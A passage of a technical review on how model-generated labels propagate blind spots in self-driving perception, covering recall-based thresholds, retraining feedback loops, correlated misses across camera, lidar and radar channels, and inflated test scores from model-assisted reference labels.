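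*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that keeping only a model's confident predictions can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that doing so may even lower accuracy in the groups where it is already lowest. Sending uncertain items to people should still help a rare group when the model is uncertain about that group's items.

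### Why a missed object has no confidence score

A classifier gives every photograph a class and a score, but a detector scores only the boxes it proposes, as formally described in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025). If it proposes no box for a pedestrian, there is no score to compare with a threshold and no uncertain label to send to a reviewer. The error rate among stored boxes also excludes missed pedestrians, so 99% of the boxes can be correct even if half of the pedestrians have no box.

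In experiments by Griffin and colleagues on the BDD driving images, raising one labeling model's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the precision of its labels from 80% to 94.5% but cut their recall from 25% to 1.5%. For all 11 combinations of labeling model and dataset that they compared in detail, the highest threshold gave the most precise labels, but training on them produced the worst detector.

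A guarantee can cover omissions if the team sets the threshold by recall. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, do this for a detector's output in bad weather, and a labeling team could use the same calculation. They start with *n* images in which people have labeled the objects. For each threshold *τ*, *R*(*τ*) is the average share of an image's objects that the detector misses. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

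*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*τ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the share of objects the team can afford to miss. The extra 1/(*n* + 1) treats the next image as if the detector will miss everything in it. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, for example, the detector may miss at most 19.2% on the labeled images.

This guarantee is also an average, and it can fail when conditions change. With the limit set at 20% of objects missed, one threshold for all weather missed 25% in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses below 20% in each, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Staying within the limit at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many to store as labels without review.

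Some budgets are impossible to meet at any threshold. Andéol and colleagues' theory assumes that the loss falls to zero at the most permissive threshold, but a loss that counts missed objects stays above zero if the detector never proposes a box for some of them. If a detector proposes no box for 30% of partly hidden pedestrians, no threshold can limit the misses in that group to 20%. Taylor and colleagues flag such budgets instead of certifying them.

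A team could also score whole frames instead of boxes. *LFA* (2026) trains a second model to predict, from the detector's internal activations, whether it has missed anything in a frame. A team could then send a frame to a reviewer even if the detector proposed no boxes. But the second model learns from frames in which a detector missed an object that appears in the reference labels. If the object is missing from those labels too, the frame can be counted as one in which the detector made no error.

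### What happens when a model's labels train its successor

The loop that Vishwakarma and colleagues studied keeps model labels out of training, but teams usually build a dataset to train on it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when the resulting model labels the next batch. The process starts with a human-labeled dataset. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k* more. All of these are added to the dataset, and a new model is trained on the full dataset.

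The researchers track a bias, such as how much more often the model predicts "dog" than people do. Let *δ* be the most that a model's predictions can differ in bias from its own training data. Under the theorem's assumptions, however many rounds the team runs, the model's bias stays within

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × *δ*

Here is a simplified version of the argument for this bound. Suppose the training data has settled at a bias of *B*. The model's new labels then have a bias of at most *B* + *δ*, and the human labels have none. Mixing *k* parts model labels with *m* parts human labels must give *B* again, so *B* = *k*(*B* + *δ*)/(*m* + *k*), which simplifies to *B* = *kδ*/*m*. Adding the model's own *δ* gives the bound.

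If people label half of the new examples, the bias can reach 2*δ*. It can reach 5*δ* if they label a fifth, and 100*δ* if they label one in a hundred. If they label none, the formula gives no limit.

The other factor, *δ*, depends on what Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration, which means that a model's labels reproduce the proportions in its training data. In their example, two thirds of the people in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels everyone a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses, whereas a model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time preserves the proportions.

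A detector with a fixed threshold behaves more like the first model. Suppose faint clusters of lidar points are pedestrians 30% of the time, and the detector correctly gives each a confidence of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels none of them. Labeling a random 30% of the clusters would preserve the number of pedestrians, but it isn't a practical fix because many of the boxes would be in the wrong places.

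Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in three settings:

- **Photographs of animals and vehicles.** Half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by 0.8 percentage points when models labeled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when they labeled half. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points because the dataset was growing.
- **Photographs of people doing things.** In activities where about 70% of the labels were "female", the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with half. Here *δ* was about 20 points, so the bound was too loose to exclude any outcome.
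- **Text completion.** A language model that searched for the likeliest text went from 2.5 quotation marks per passage to 5.7 in 13 rounds, more than the estimated bound allowed. One that sampled its words went only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The first result is the most relevant to a labeling team because average accuracy rose while the bias grew. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that research on generative models has found something similar, with rare patterns fading first while average performance looks stable.

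The bound assumes that the *m* human labels are unbiased. Labels made by correcting the model's proposals don't meet this condition, because they tend to keep part of the model's error. A pipeline in which people review every frame may therefore have a much smaller *m* than its records suggest. The people a model evaluates can also change their behavior in response to it. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a version of this process in which applicants adapt to an admissions model, and shows that with too few human labels the model eventually accepts everyone.

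### What recent work on detectors adds

Several recent papers retrain a detector on its own labels to improve it. *GiPL* (2026) starts with a few human labels, has the detector label the remaining images, removes duplicates and retrains. It calls this a "positive iterative cycle". *DINOSTAR* (2025) starts with labels that statistical rules produce from roadside lidar scans, and argues that a detector retrained on its own output becomes more resilient to the rules' errors. *Enhancing Pseudo-Boxes via Data-Level LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Unsupervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that self-labeling has also improved 3D detectors that use no human labels, although some methods need dozens of rounds.

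These claims are plausible for scattered errors, but less so for omissions that affect a whole kind of object. *Seg2Box* (2025) warns that self-training treats objects without a generated label as background, and that such errors can accumulate over the rounds. Its method uses class labels for individual lidar points to identify points that belong to an object without a box, and leaves those points out of training. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026) similarly excludes regions that may contain unlabeled objects. This keeps the next model from learning that those regions are empty, but doesn't teach it what they contain.

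Generated labels can omit many objects. In *Unified Unsupervised and Sparsely-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2026), generated 3D boxes had a precision of 85–93% but a recall of 22–35%. Adding rougher labels, which gave an object's position and an assumed average size, raised recall to 55–67% but lowered precision to 64–83%.

Methods that resist label noise may not help with a blind spot. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) trains two driving detectors together on another model's labels, and relies on networks learning clean, simple patterns before noise. But leaving people in wheelchairs unboxed is also a simple pattern. A detector could learn it early, and the few correct wheelchair labels would then look like noise.

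*DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) is the clearest example of a loop that repairs weaknesses. After each round, its developers test the detector on a labeled validation set, find the scenes and categories where it does badly, and generate synthetic training examples of them. Average precision rose in every round, by 0.9 to 1.8 points between the first and third. Because the developers use the validation labels to find weaknesses, this loop can't target a kind of object that those labels omit.

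### The hidden pedestrians over several rounds

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine for the partly hidden pedestrians in the earlier example, of whom the labeling model found 30%. Let *q* be the model's recall on this group and *h* the addition rate. After review, the labels contain the pedestrians the model found plus a share *h* of those it missed. Suppose a new model trained on these labels reproduces a share *g* of that coverage on the next drives. Its recall is then

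next *q* = *g*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*]

Let *g* be 0.74, an illustrative value. With an addition rate of 25%, the first round of labels covers 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5% of the group, and the next model finds 0.74 × 47.5%, or about 35%. If each new model then labels the next batch, recall develops as follows:

| Addition rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
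| 25% | 30% | 35% | 38% | 40% | 41% | 42% |
| 5% | 30% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| 0% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 12% | 7% | 0% |

The last column comes from setting the next *q* equal to the current one, which gives *q* = *gh*/(1 − *g*(1 − *h*)). The starting recall doesn't appear in this formula, so a better first model only delays the result.

Retraining can therefore shrink a blind spot or enlarge it, depending in this example mainly on how many missing labels people add. Recall on hidden pedestrians starts at 30% and rises only if the addition rate is above about 15%; below that rate, it falls. Even in the favorable case, the reviewed labels eventually cover only 56% of the group. In auto-labeling nobody adds labels, so the bottom row applies unless the team brings in information from elsewhere.

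A better training method also helps. If *g* were 0.95, an addition rate of 5% would bring recall to about 49% instead of 12%. But with no additions, recall still falls to zero for any *g* below 1.

### What the linear formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a new model finds a fixed share of what its labels cover. Real detectors can do better, because they also recognize unlabeled objects that resemble labeled ones. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) deleted 30% of the labels in each class at random. Its detector still gave fairly high scores to objects like those that had lost their labels, though lower than to labeled ones. Training methods can strengthen this effect. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) treats unlabeled regions as unknown instead of as background, and its detector proposes more of the objects that the labels omit. If a detector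 generalizes well enough in this way, *g* could exceed 1, and recall could rise without people adding labels.

Griffin and colleagues' results also don't show a linear relationship between label recall and detector performance. When the recall of their BDD labels fell from 25% to 1.5%, the average precision of the resulting detector fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, compared with 0.43 for human labels. But these scores are averaged over classes and thresholds, and for riders and motorcycles, detectors trained on model labels scored between 0 and 0.04, compared with 0.31 and 0.32 for human labels. Some of the labeling models had not labeled these classes at all, so the new detector had no similar examples to generalize from. Griffin and colleagues suggest that more descriptive class names in the prompt could fix this.

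Thresholds can make the change abrupt. If a detector's confidence in hidden pedestrians roughly matches the share of them labeled in its training data, it might score many of them at about 0.47 after the first round. A pipeline with a threshold of 0.4 would store most of those boxes, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would store few.

Repair and decline would also both be slower under Taori and Hashimoto's procedure because it keeps all the earlier data, whereas in the formula each model is trained only on the latest labels.

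The addition rate is also unlikely to stay constant. As the model improves, the pedestrians it still misses will tend to be harder for reviewers to see, and reviewers may search less carefully once the proposals look good. If the rate fell from 25% to 10% and stayed there, recall would eventually settle near 22%, below its starting level.

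## How one labeling model's blind spot reaches redundant channels

The retraining example followed a single detector, but a self-driving car usually has several perception channels. The argument for this redundancy relies largely on the physics of the sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors". For example, bad weather impairs a camera much more than a radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead a radar but are unlikely to mislead a camera.

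Each redundant channel runs a neural network on its sensor's data. If all the networks learned from one labeling model's output, they can share its blind spot even though their sensors work differently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns of a similar problem with faults on the road. Software that combines data from several sensors is often designed on the assumption that they degrade independently, which can be wrong when a software fault corrupts or delays the data before the software combines it. A labeling error enters even earlier, during training.

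### Why two different networks learn the same omission

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the labels. The radar network in *RODNet* (2021), for example, outputs a confidence *c* for each class at each position around the car. In simplified form, the loss is −ln *c* where the labels contain a pedestrian and −ln(1 − *c*) everywhere else. If the labels omit a real pedestrian, a confidence of 0.9 at her position adds 2.3 to the loss, while a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence there, even though the pedestrian is real. Training a camera network on the same labels with a similar loss also lowers its confidence there, whatever its architecture.

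One omission has little effect, because the network adjusts to all similar examples together. If a share *f* of them have labels, the average loss is

−*f* ln *c* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*)

This is lowest when *c* = *f*. Suppose the labels omit a random 20% of pedestrians. Whatever a particular pedestrian looks like, about 80% of similar pedestrians have labels, so the confidence settles near 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5 keeps the detection. Two channels trained on the same incomplete labels can both still detect the pedestrian.

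Suppose the labeling model omits 95% of people in wheelchairs and few other people. Both networks learn to give people in wheelchairs a score near 0.05, and both discard the detection. Adding more recordings labeled by the same model doesn't help, because the labels omit the same share of people in wheelchairs.

Random and systematic labeling errors can be hard to tell apart in a single frame. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) shows an automatically labeled image with no box around the car immediately in front. Training would mostly average out an occasional miss like this, but if the labeling software usually missed cars that close, every network trained on its labels could learn to treat them as background.

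### How the same labels get into several channels

A labeling model's blind spot can reach both lidar and camera detectors most simply through a shared set of 3D boxes. A lidar detector can learn from these boxes directly. For a camera detector that needs 2D rectangles, software can calculate where the eight corners of each box fall in the image and draw a rectangle around them. A missing 3D box then leaves the object unlabeled for the lidar detector and in every camera image that shows it. Waymo's labelers avoided this in its perception dataset by drawing the camera rectangles separately. In the development pipeline Abbaspour and colleagues describe, offline models that use both camera and lidar data produce the 3D labels, so an omission there could affect the networks for both sensors.

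Boxes made from lidar can also omit objects that are clearly visible in camera images. This can happen when CTRL deletes boxes that contain no lidar points.

#### Radar networks that learn from lidar or camera labels

Radar labels depend on other sensors even more, because people find raw radar data hard to read. *Rethinking of Radar's Role* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares eight labeled radar datasets, including its own, CRUW. Labels came from lidar in at least four of them and from cameras in three. The new radar network described in *RadarOSV* (2026) still takes its object classes from lidar labels by default.

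The way software transfers labels affects which objects go unlabeled. In *Probabilistic Oriented Object Detection in Automotive Radar* (2020), lidar detectors propose boxes and the software discards those with a weak radar response, so an object needs both a lidar detection and a clear radar return to get a label. *RODNet* multiplies a probability map from a camera detector by one from peaks in the radar signal. Where the camera map is close to zero, the product is too, however strong the radar peak. *Automatic Labelling & Semantic Segmentation with 4D Radar Tensors* (2025) uses camera-based labels within 25 meters and labels from a lidar detector beyond that, so whether camera or lidar failures affect the labels depends on distance.

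Weather can affect such labels too. In *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels*, Hu, Alsakabi and colleagues (2025) label radar points from camera images and examine how different levels of fog affect the result.

Transfer can also add labels that a radar network can't learn from. According to *RTNH+* (2023), 25.58% of the labels in K-Radar, a large radar dataset, mark objects that the lidar on the roof could detect but the radar near the bumper could not. A network trained to report objects that are missing from the radar data is likely to produce more false alarms.

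#### Suppliers that use the same foundation model

A carmaker could also buy its camera and radar software from two suppliers that both pre-label with the same foundation model. This is plausible because such models are widely available. Abbaspour and colleagues mention that Encord, a commercial labeling platform, has built in SAM 2, which OpenBox also used. But there seems to be no published case of two suppliers for one car sharing a labeling model.

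Two public radar datasets, CRUW and CARRADA, offer a partial parallel. Separate research groups made them, but both groups ran the image detector Mask R-CNN on camera images to help label the radar data. The two copies may have been trained differently, so they didn't necessarily miss the same objects. *Raw Radar data based Object Detection and Heading estimation using Cross Attention* (2022) uses CARRADA but warns against relying directly on its automatic labels, and corrects them before training.

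### What happens to objects that only the radar sees

*Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (Xie, Lisus and Barfoot, 2026) used lidar to label vehicles for a radar that scans all around the car. Its dataset, Boreas Road Trip, covers 643 kilometers of driving. Two lidar detectors each processed every frame in six ways, and the software discarded any vehicle that appeared in fewer than three of the 12 results. It then linked the remaining boxes into tracks, smoothed each vehicle's path, and calculated where the vehicle was when the radar beam swept over it. This produced about 3.8 million radar boxes.

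On 749 human-labeled frames, smoothing reduced missed vehicles from 2,255 to 1,481. But as Xie and colleagues point out, it can't recover a vehicle that the detectors never found.

The researchers consider the reliance on lidar the main limitation of their labels. Radar is attractive partly because it can detect vehicles hidden from lidar, but the labels may omit those vehicles, along with others obscured by bad weather or dust. When vehicles are missing from the labels, the radar network is penalized for detecting them in both training and testing, which limits how far it can learn to outperform lidar. The researchers plan to add manual radar labels for scenes where the lidar has a poor view. They don't estimate how many vehicles only the radar detected.

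Sun, Paek and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient 4D Radar Data Auto-labeling Method using LiDAR-based Object Detection Network*, measured the effect of lidar-based labels on a radar network. They worked with K-Radar, which includes sleet and heavy snow. In those conditions, as *K-Radar* (2022) explains, the lidar loses some objects ahead of the car, and in heavy snow a lot of snow builds up on the front of the sensor. The researchers trained the same radar network on labels made by people and on labels from a lidar detector, then tested each version against human labels. The table gives AP for cars, with an IoU threshold of 0.3:

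| Training labels for the radar network | All weather | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 48.2 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| From the lidar detector | 46.3 | 28.6 | 50.4 |
| From the lidar detector, leaving out sleet and heavy snow | 45.1 | 10.1 | 42.2 |

The lidar-based labels contained only 59% of the objects that people had labeled. Training on them lowered the radar network's overall score by just 1.9 points but its score in sleet by 19.5 points, a drop that the overall score doesn't reveal.

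Poor lidar performance doesn't fully explain the difference between sleet and heavy snow, because the lidar detector scored lower in heavy snow (50.1) than in sleet (59.4). Location may also matter, since about half of the labeled objects in the sleet recordings were in parking lots, which were not recorded in any other weather. The radar network could make up for bad labels in heavy snow by learning from better labels on similar roads in clearer weather, but it had no clearer-weather labels for parking lots.

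The last row shows that discarding the badly labeled sleet data made the network perform worse. The incomplete labels still marked some cars in sleet, and the network learned more with them than it did without any sleet examples.

This comparison can't measure the loss of objects that only the radar detected. The people who labeled K-Radar also used the lidar data as their guide, so such objects would tend to be missing from both sets of training labels and from the test labels.

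Some teams do keep objects that another sensor can barely detect. Radar signals can reach a hidden object by bouncing off other surfaces, and *TJ4DRadSet*'s (2022) human annotators included objects that were visible this way but had few lidar points. *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022) reports that CARRADA's labeling software can keep tracking an object in the radar data after it disappears from the camera image.

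### How many pedestrians two channels miss together

In the example of 100,000 pedestrians, 2,000 are partly hidden by parked cars, and the model trained on the first round of reviewed labels found about 35% of them. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel both learn from those labels, and each finds 97% of ordinary pedestrians and 35% of hidden ones. Each channel then misses:

- 3% of 98,000 ordinary pedestrians, or 2,940
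- 65% of 2,000 hidden pedestrians, or 1,300

That makes 4,240 pedestrians, or 4.24%. If the two channels' misses were independent, both would miss the same person with probability 0.0424 × 0.0424, or about 0.0018, which is about 180 joint misses in 100,000.

But both channels are much worse on hidden pedestrians, so the calculation has to treat the groups separately. If the misses are independent within each group, both channels miss 0.03 × 0.03 × 98,000, or 88, of the ordinary pedestrians and 0.65 × 0.65 × 2,000, or 845, of the hidden ones, for a total of 933. In the worst case, both channels miss the same 1,300 hidden pedestrians, and the total rises to 1,388.

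| Assumption about the two channels' misses | Ordinary pedestrians | Hidden pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | | | 180 |
| Independent within each group | 88 | 845 | 933 |
| Independent for ordinary pedestrians, identical for hidden ones | 88 | 1,300 | 1,388 |

A team that measured a miss rate of 4.24% for each channel and multiplied the two rates would therefore underestimate joint misses by a factor of five to eight. Problems like this are why safety standards call for an analysis of dependent failures. If the test labels omitted some of the pedestrians that the channels missed, the measured miss rates would already be too low.

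A third channel with the same weakness would help much less than expected. Multiplying three miss rates of 4.24% predicts about 8 joint misses in 100,000. If misses are independent only within each group, there are 552 joint misses, because all three channels miss 0.65³, or 27%, of the hidden pedestrians.

Incomplete labels cause only part of this excess. A parked car makes a pedestrian harder for both sensors to detect, so the channels would share some misses even with perfect labels. If complete labels would have let each channel find 60% of hidden pedestrians, joint misses would have been 88 + 0.40 × 0.40 × 2,000, or 408. The incomplete labels would then account for 525 of the 933 joint misses. If only one channel had complete labels, there would be 608 joint misses.

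These totals also assume that the car reacts when either channel detects someone, so it would react to both channels' false alarms. If it reacted only when both channels detected someone, it would fail to react to 7,547 pedestrians in the 933 case, because a miss by either channel would prevent a reaction.

#### How correlation limits redundancy

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, describe this dependence with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when two channels' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. If each channel fails with a small probability *p*, then

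probability that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

When failures are rare, even a small correlation makes the first term dominate. If each channel fails once in 10,000 cases, independent channels would fail together once in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to about once in a million. In the pedestrian example, 933 joint misses correspond to a correlation of 0.19, and 1,388 to one of 0.30.

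The formula also affects how much testing a redundant system needs. If the channels were independent, a team could test each one separately to a modest standard and multiply the results. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### What experiments have measured

Camera and lidar detectors do miss the same objects more often than independence predicts. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector of each kind on nuScenes and recorded which of 187,544 labeled objects each one found. The table gives miss rates calculated from their results:

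| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The miss rates are high partly because an object counted as missed if the detector's box had low confidence or overlapped the label too little. Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, but it can't fully explain the excess, which appears in every distance band. Objects at the same distance still differ in size and in how hidden they are, and these differences affect both detectors.

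The results don't show how much the labels contribute. Both detectors were scored on the same human-drawn boxes and were presumably trained on the same kind. Cao and colleagues had no pair with separate labels to compare them with. The count also leaves out any object the human labelers missed.

Gottschalk and colleagues come closer to comparing shared and separate training data, although only on simple classification tasks. They trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten letters. The two networks' errors had a correlation of 0.71 when both learned from the same images and 0.58 when each learned from different images. For networks classifying small photographs, using different training images lowered the correlation from about 0.74 to 0.66. Giving the two networks different architectures made almost no difference, which counts against relying on architecture alone to keep channels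 independent.

Separate training images did not make joint failures rarer, however, because the networks were also less accurate. With the reported averages, the exact version of the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5% for letters in both cases, while the rate for photographs rises from about 22% to 26%. The separate images also came from the same labeled dataset, so any labeling habit would have affected both networks. In another test, networks that saw 3D digits from different angles had a correlation of only about 0.25. This suggests different inputs can help more than different training images, though the tasks weren't the same.

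No published driving experiment seems to have compared how often two detectors miss the same objects when they are trained on shared labels and on separate ones. One could train a camera detector and a lidar detector on one labeling model's output, then retrain one of them on labels from an unrelated source. A third set of labels, made independently of the other two, could then be used to count the objects both detectors missed before and after the retraining.

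### Why the dependence may be weaker than feared

A second channel inherits a blind spot only to the extent that its network can tell the affected objects apart from others. The reviewed labels in the example omit 52.5% of hidden pedestrians but only 1.8% of all pedestrians. If a radar received nearly the same signal from a pedestrian behind a parked car as from one in the open, its network couldn't distinguish the two groups. Because 98.2% of all pedestrians have labels, its confidence would settle near 0.98 for both. The omissions would then be close to random for the radar, even though they are systematic for a camera. In practice, a parked car probably weakens or distorts the signal, so the radar would inherit part of the blind spot.

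Weather tests by Sun and colleagues partly support this. The researchers expected radar data to look similar in all weather, so that a network could apply what it learned in good conditions to bad ones. When trained only on normal and overcast weather, the radar network scored 61.0 in fog and just 6.8 in sleet, where the data included unfamiliar parking lots. When trained on all weather, it scored 78.4 in fog.

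Networks can also find objects that the labeling sensor would have missed. *RODNet* shows its radar network detecting two pedestrians who are almost completely hidden in the camera image, and a pedestrian and a cyclist whom the camera misses in strong light. But the researchers kept recordings with poor camera images out of the training set, so the network never learned from labels that left such people out. The results are good evidence that a radar network can generalize beyond what a camera captures, but weaker evidence that it would still detect these people if its training labels had repeatedly marked them as background.

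A second sensor still helps when both sensors' networks share labels. In the nuScenes test, the camera detector found 42% of labeled pedestrians and the lidar detector found 49%, but at least one of them found 63%. The benefit would have been larger if the two detectors' misses had been independent.

How the car combines its channels also matters. If it reacts to a detection from either channel, only one needs to detect an object. But a fusion network trained on the same labels as the channels could discard a pedestrian that one of them had correctly detected.

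Some obstacle checks don't use labels. Radar software has long used a rule called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which flags reflections that stand out from their surroundings. Because the rule isn't trained, it can't learn to ignore a pedestrian in a wheelchair. But it also can't identify what it has found, and *RODNet* reports that it produces many false detections. In the paper's tests, two systems that used a neural network to classify CFAR detections scored an average precision (AP) of 79 and 85 on easy recordings but only 7 and 11 on hard ones. A car can't brake for every reflection, so its software has to filter them, and a filter trained on the shared labels could bring the blind spot back.

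## How model-written labels distort test scores

A team that wants two channels to back each other up will test them first. If the same labeling model helped write the test labels, the test can miss the blind spot that the channels share and can give a better channel a lower score.

### Measured recall and true recall

Suppose a team tests on the 100,000 pedestrians from the earlier example and uses the reviewed labels as its reference. Only 950 of the 2,000 pedestrians behind parked cars have labels. One channel, trained on labels from the same pipeline, finds 627 of the 950 labeled pedestrians and 73 of the 1,050 unlabeled ones. Its measured recall on hidden pedestrians is 627/950, or 66%, but its true recall is 700/2,000, or 35%.

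A better channel finds 90% of all 2,000 people, 855 with labels and 945 without. Its measured recall is correct at 90%, but its 945 detections of unlabeled people count as false alarms. The table covers hidden pedestrians only and assumes that neither channel reports anyone who isn't there.

| | Channel with the blind spot | Better channel |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 35% | 90% |
| Measured recall | 66% | 90% |
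| Real people counted as false alarms | 73 | 945 |
| Measured precision | 90% | 47.5% |
| Measured F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| F1 with complete labels | 0.52 | 0.95 |

On measured F1, the channel that misses 65% of hidden pedestrians beats the one that misses 10%.

A short formula shows where the inflated recall comes from. Let *c* be the share of objects that have labels, *L* the channel's recall on those objects, and *U* its recall on the unlabeled ones. Measured recall is just *L*, while true recall is *cL* + (1 − *c*)*U*. Subtracting gives

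measured recall − true recall = (1 − *c*) × (*L* − *U*)

For the channel with the blind spot, recall is inflated by 0.525 × (0.66 − 0.07), or 31 percentage points. Recall is inflated when a channel misses the same people as the labels do, which is likely when the channel is trained on the same labeling model's output. If the labels omitted pedestrians at random, *L* and *U* would be about equal and the inflation would be close to zero.

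The team can't calculate *U* from its test labels. Even if it knew that 1,050 hidden pedestrians had no label, it could conclude only that the channel's true recall was between 31% and 84%.

Most of this disappears in the average over all pedestrians. Suppose both channels also find 97% of ordinary pedestrians, whether or not those pedestrians are labeled. Over all pedestrians, the better channel then has a measured recall of 96.9% and a precision of 98.2%, compared with 96.7% and 99.1% for the other channel. The team sees almost no gain in recall and twice as many false alarms. If it raises the better channel's confidence threshold to remove them, it will discard detections of real people.

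Tests of redundancy have the same problem. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel both have the blind spot and the recall figures above, and their misses are independent within the labeled and unlabeled groups. About 110 labeled hidden pedestrians and about 909 unlabeled ones are then missed by both channels, but the test records only the labeled ones.

### Two parsers and three sets of labels

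Those numbers are illustrative, but linguists have measured a similar effect. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether correcting a program's output produces reference labels that favor that program. The programs were parsers, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and name the relationship. In "you need help", "help" depends on "need" and is its object.

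The researchers took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and ran two parsers on them, Turbo and RBG. Five students at MIT did the labeling. They had trained for two months and then spent five months labeling similar essays, so they were far more experienced than typical crowdworkers. For each sentence, the researchers assigned the students at random to five jobs:

1. One student labeled the sentence from scratch.
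2. Another corrected the first student's labels.
3. Another corrected Turbo's output.
4. Another corrected RBG's output.
5. The last one judged the finished versions wherever they differed.

The students who corrected the labels didn't know whether a person or a parser had written them. The researchers also made the students delete a symbol from each line they accepted in full, to discourage them from approving labels without looking.

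This produced three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The researchers then scored both parsers' original output against each set. The table gives the percentage of words for which a parser had both the right head and the right relationship:

| Reference labels | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, corrected by a person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Written by Turbo, corrected by a person | 89.2 | 84.9 |
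| Written by RBG, corrected by a person | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, tie on the human-made labels. On labels corrected from Turbo's output, Turbo leads by 4.3 points, and on labels corrected from RBG's output, RBG leads by 3.5. A team with only one of the corrected sets would have concluded that the parser it used for pre-labeling was clearly better.

Much of the gain comes from errors that reviewers left uncorrected. Turbo got 17.7% of the words wrong, judged by the human-made labels, but the students who reviewed its output changed only 10.8% of the words.

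#### Why each parser also gained on the other's labels

Each parser also scored higher on labels corrected from the other parser's output than on the human-made ones, by about 2.5 points on average. This affects comparisons between supposedly independent systems. Turbo and RBG use different training algorithms and text features, but they were trained on the same labeled sentences and gave the same answer for 87% of the words in the essays. When a student accepted one of these shared answers from Turbo, it raised RBG's score too.

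A team might therefore pre-label its test set with a model that neither channel uses. Judging by the parser results, this would reduce the distortion but not remove it. The average gain was 6.3 points on labels from a parser's own output and 2.5 on labels from the other parser's, so about 40% of the gain remained. If a camera channel and a lidar channel both share errors with the outside model, both scores will be too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

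#### Were the shared answers wrong?

A higher score may be deserved, because people make mistakes when they label from scratch, and a parser's proposal could have helped a student avoid some of them. The fifth student's judgments address this. The judges didn't know where each version came from. Depending on the kind of label, they preferred the human-made version to the Turbo-based one in 62% to 64% of disagreements, and to the RBG-based one in 57% to 61%. Human labels were better overall, but the judges often preferred the corrected parser output.

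The results depended a good deal on whether the parsers agreed. When a student had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the human label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had given the same answer, the judges were almost evenly split on the word's class (such as noun or verb) and its relationship, preferring the human label 52% of the time for each. In these cases, they clearly favored the human label only for the choice of head, at 58%.

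Labels the two parsers agreed on were not clearly worse than human ones, so part of the 2.5-point gain may have reflected real accuracy. Berzak and colleagues suggest having people review the labels that several parsers agree on and label everything else from scratch.

This suggestion is riskier for object detection. A parser labels every word, so whenever two parsers agree, there is a label for a reviewer to check. Two detectors can also agree by both leaving a region without a box, and a reviewer who checks only the boxes they share won't look at that region.

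### GPT-4's score on labels it influenced

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found a larger effect with language models. In their experiment, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, they labeled 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 labels for what the speaker was talking about, such as a reason for getting vaccinated. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label went into the reference set if at least three chose it.

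Some workers saw only the excerpt. Others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as a list under the text, as a list that named AI as the source, or as choices already highlighted in the tool. GPT-4's labels stayed the same throughout, so any change in its score came from the reference labels.

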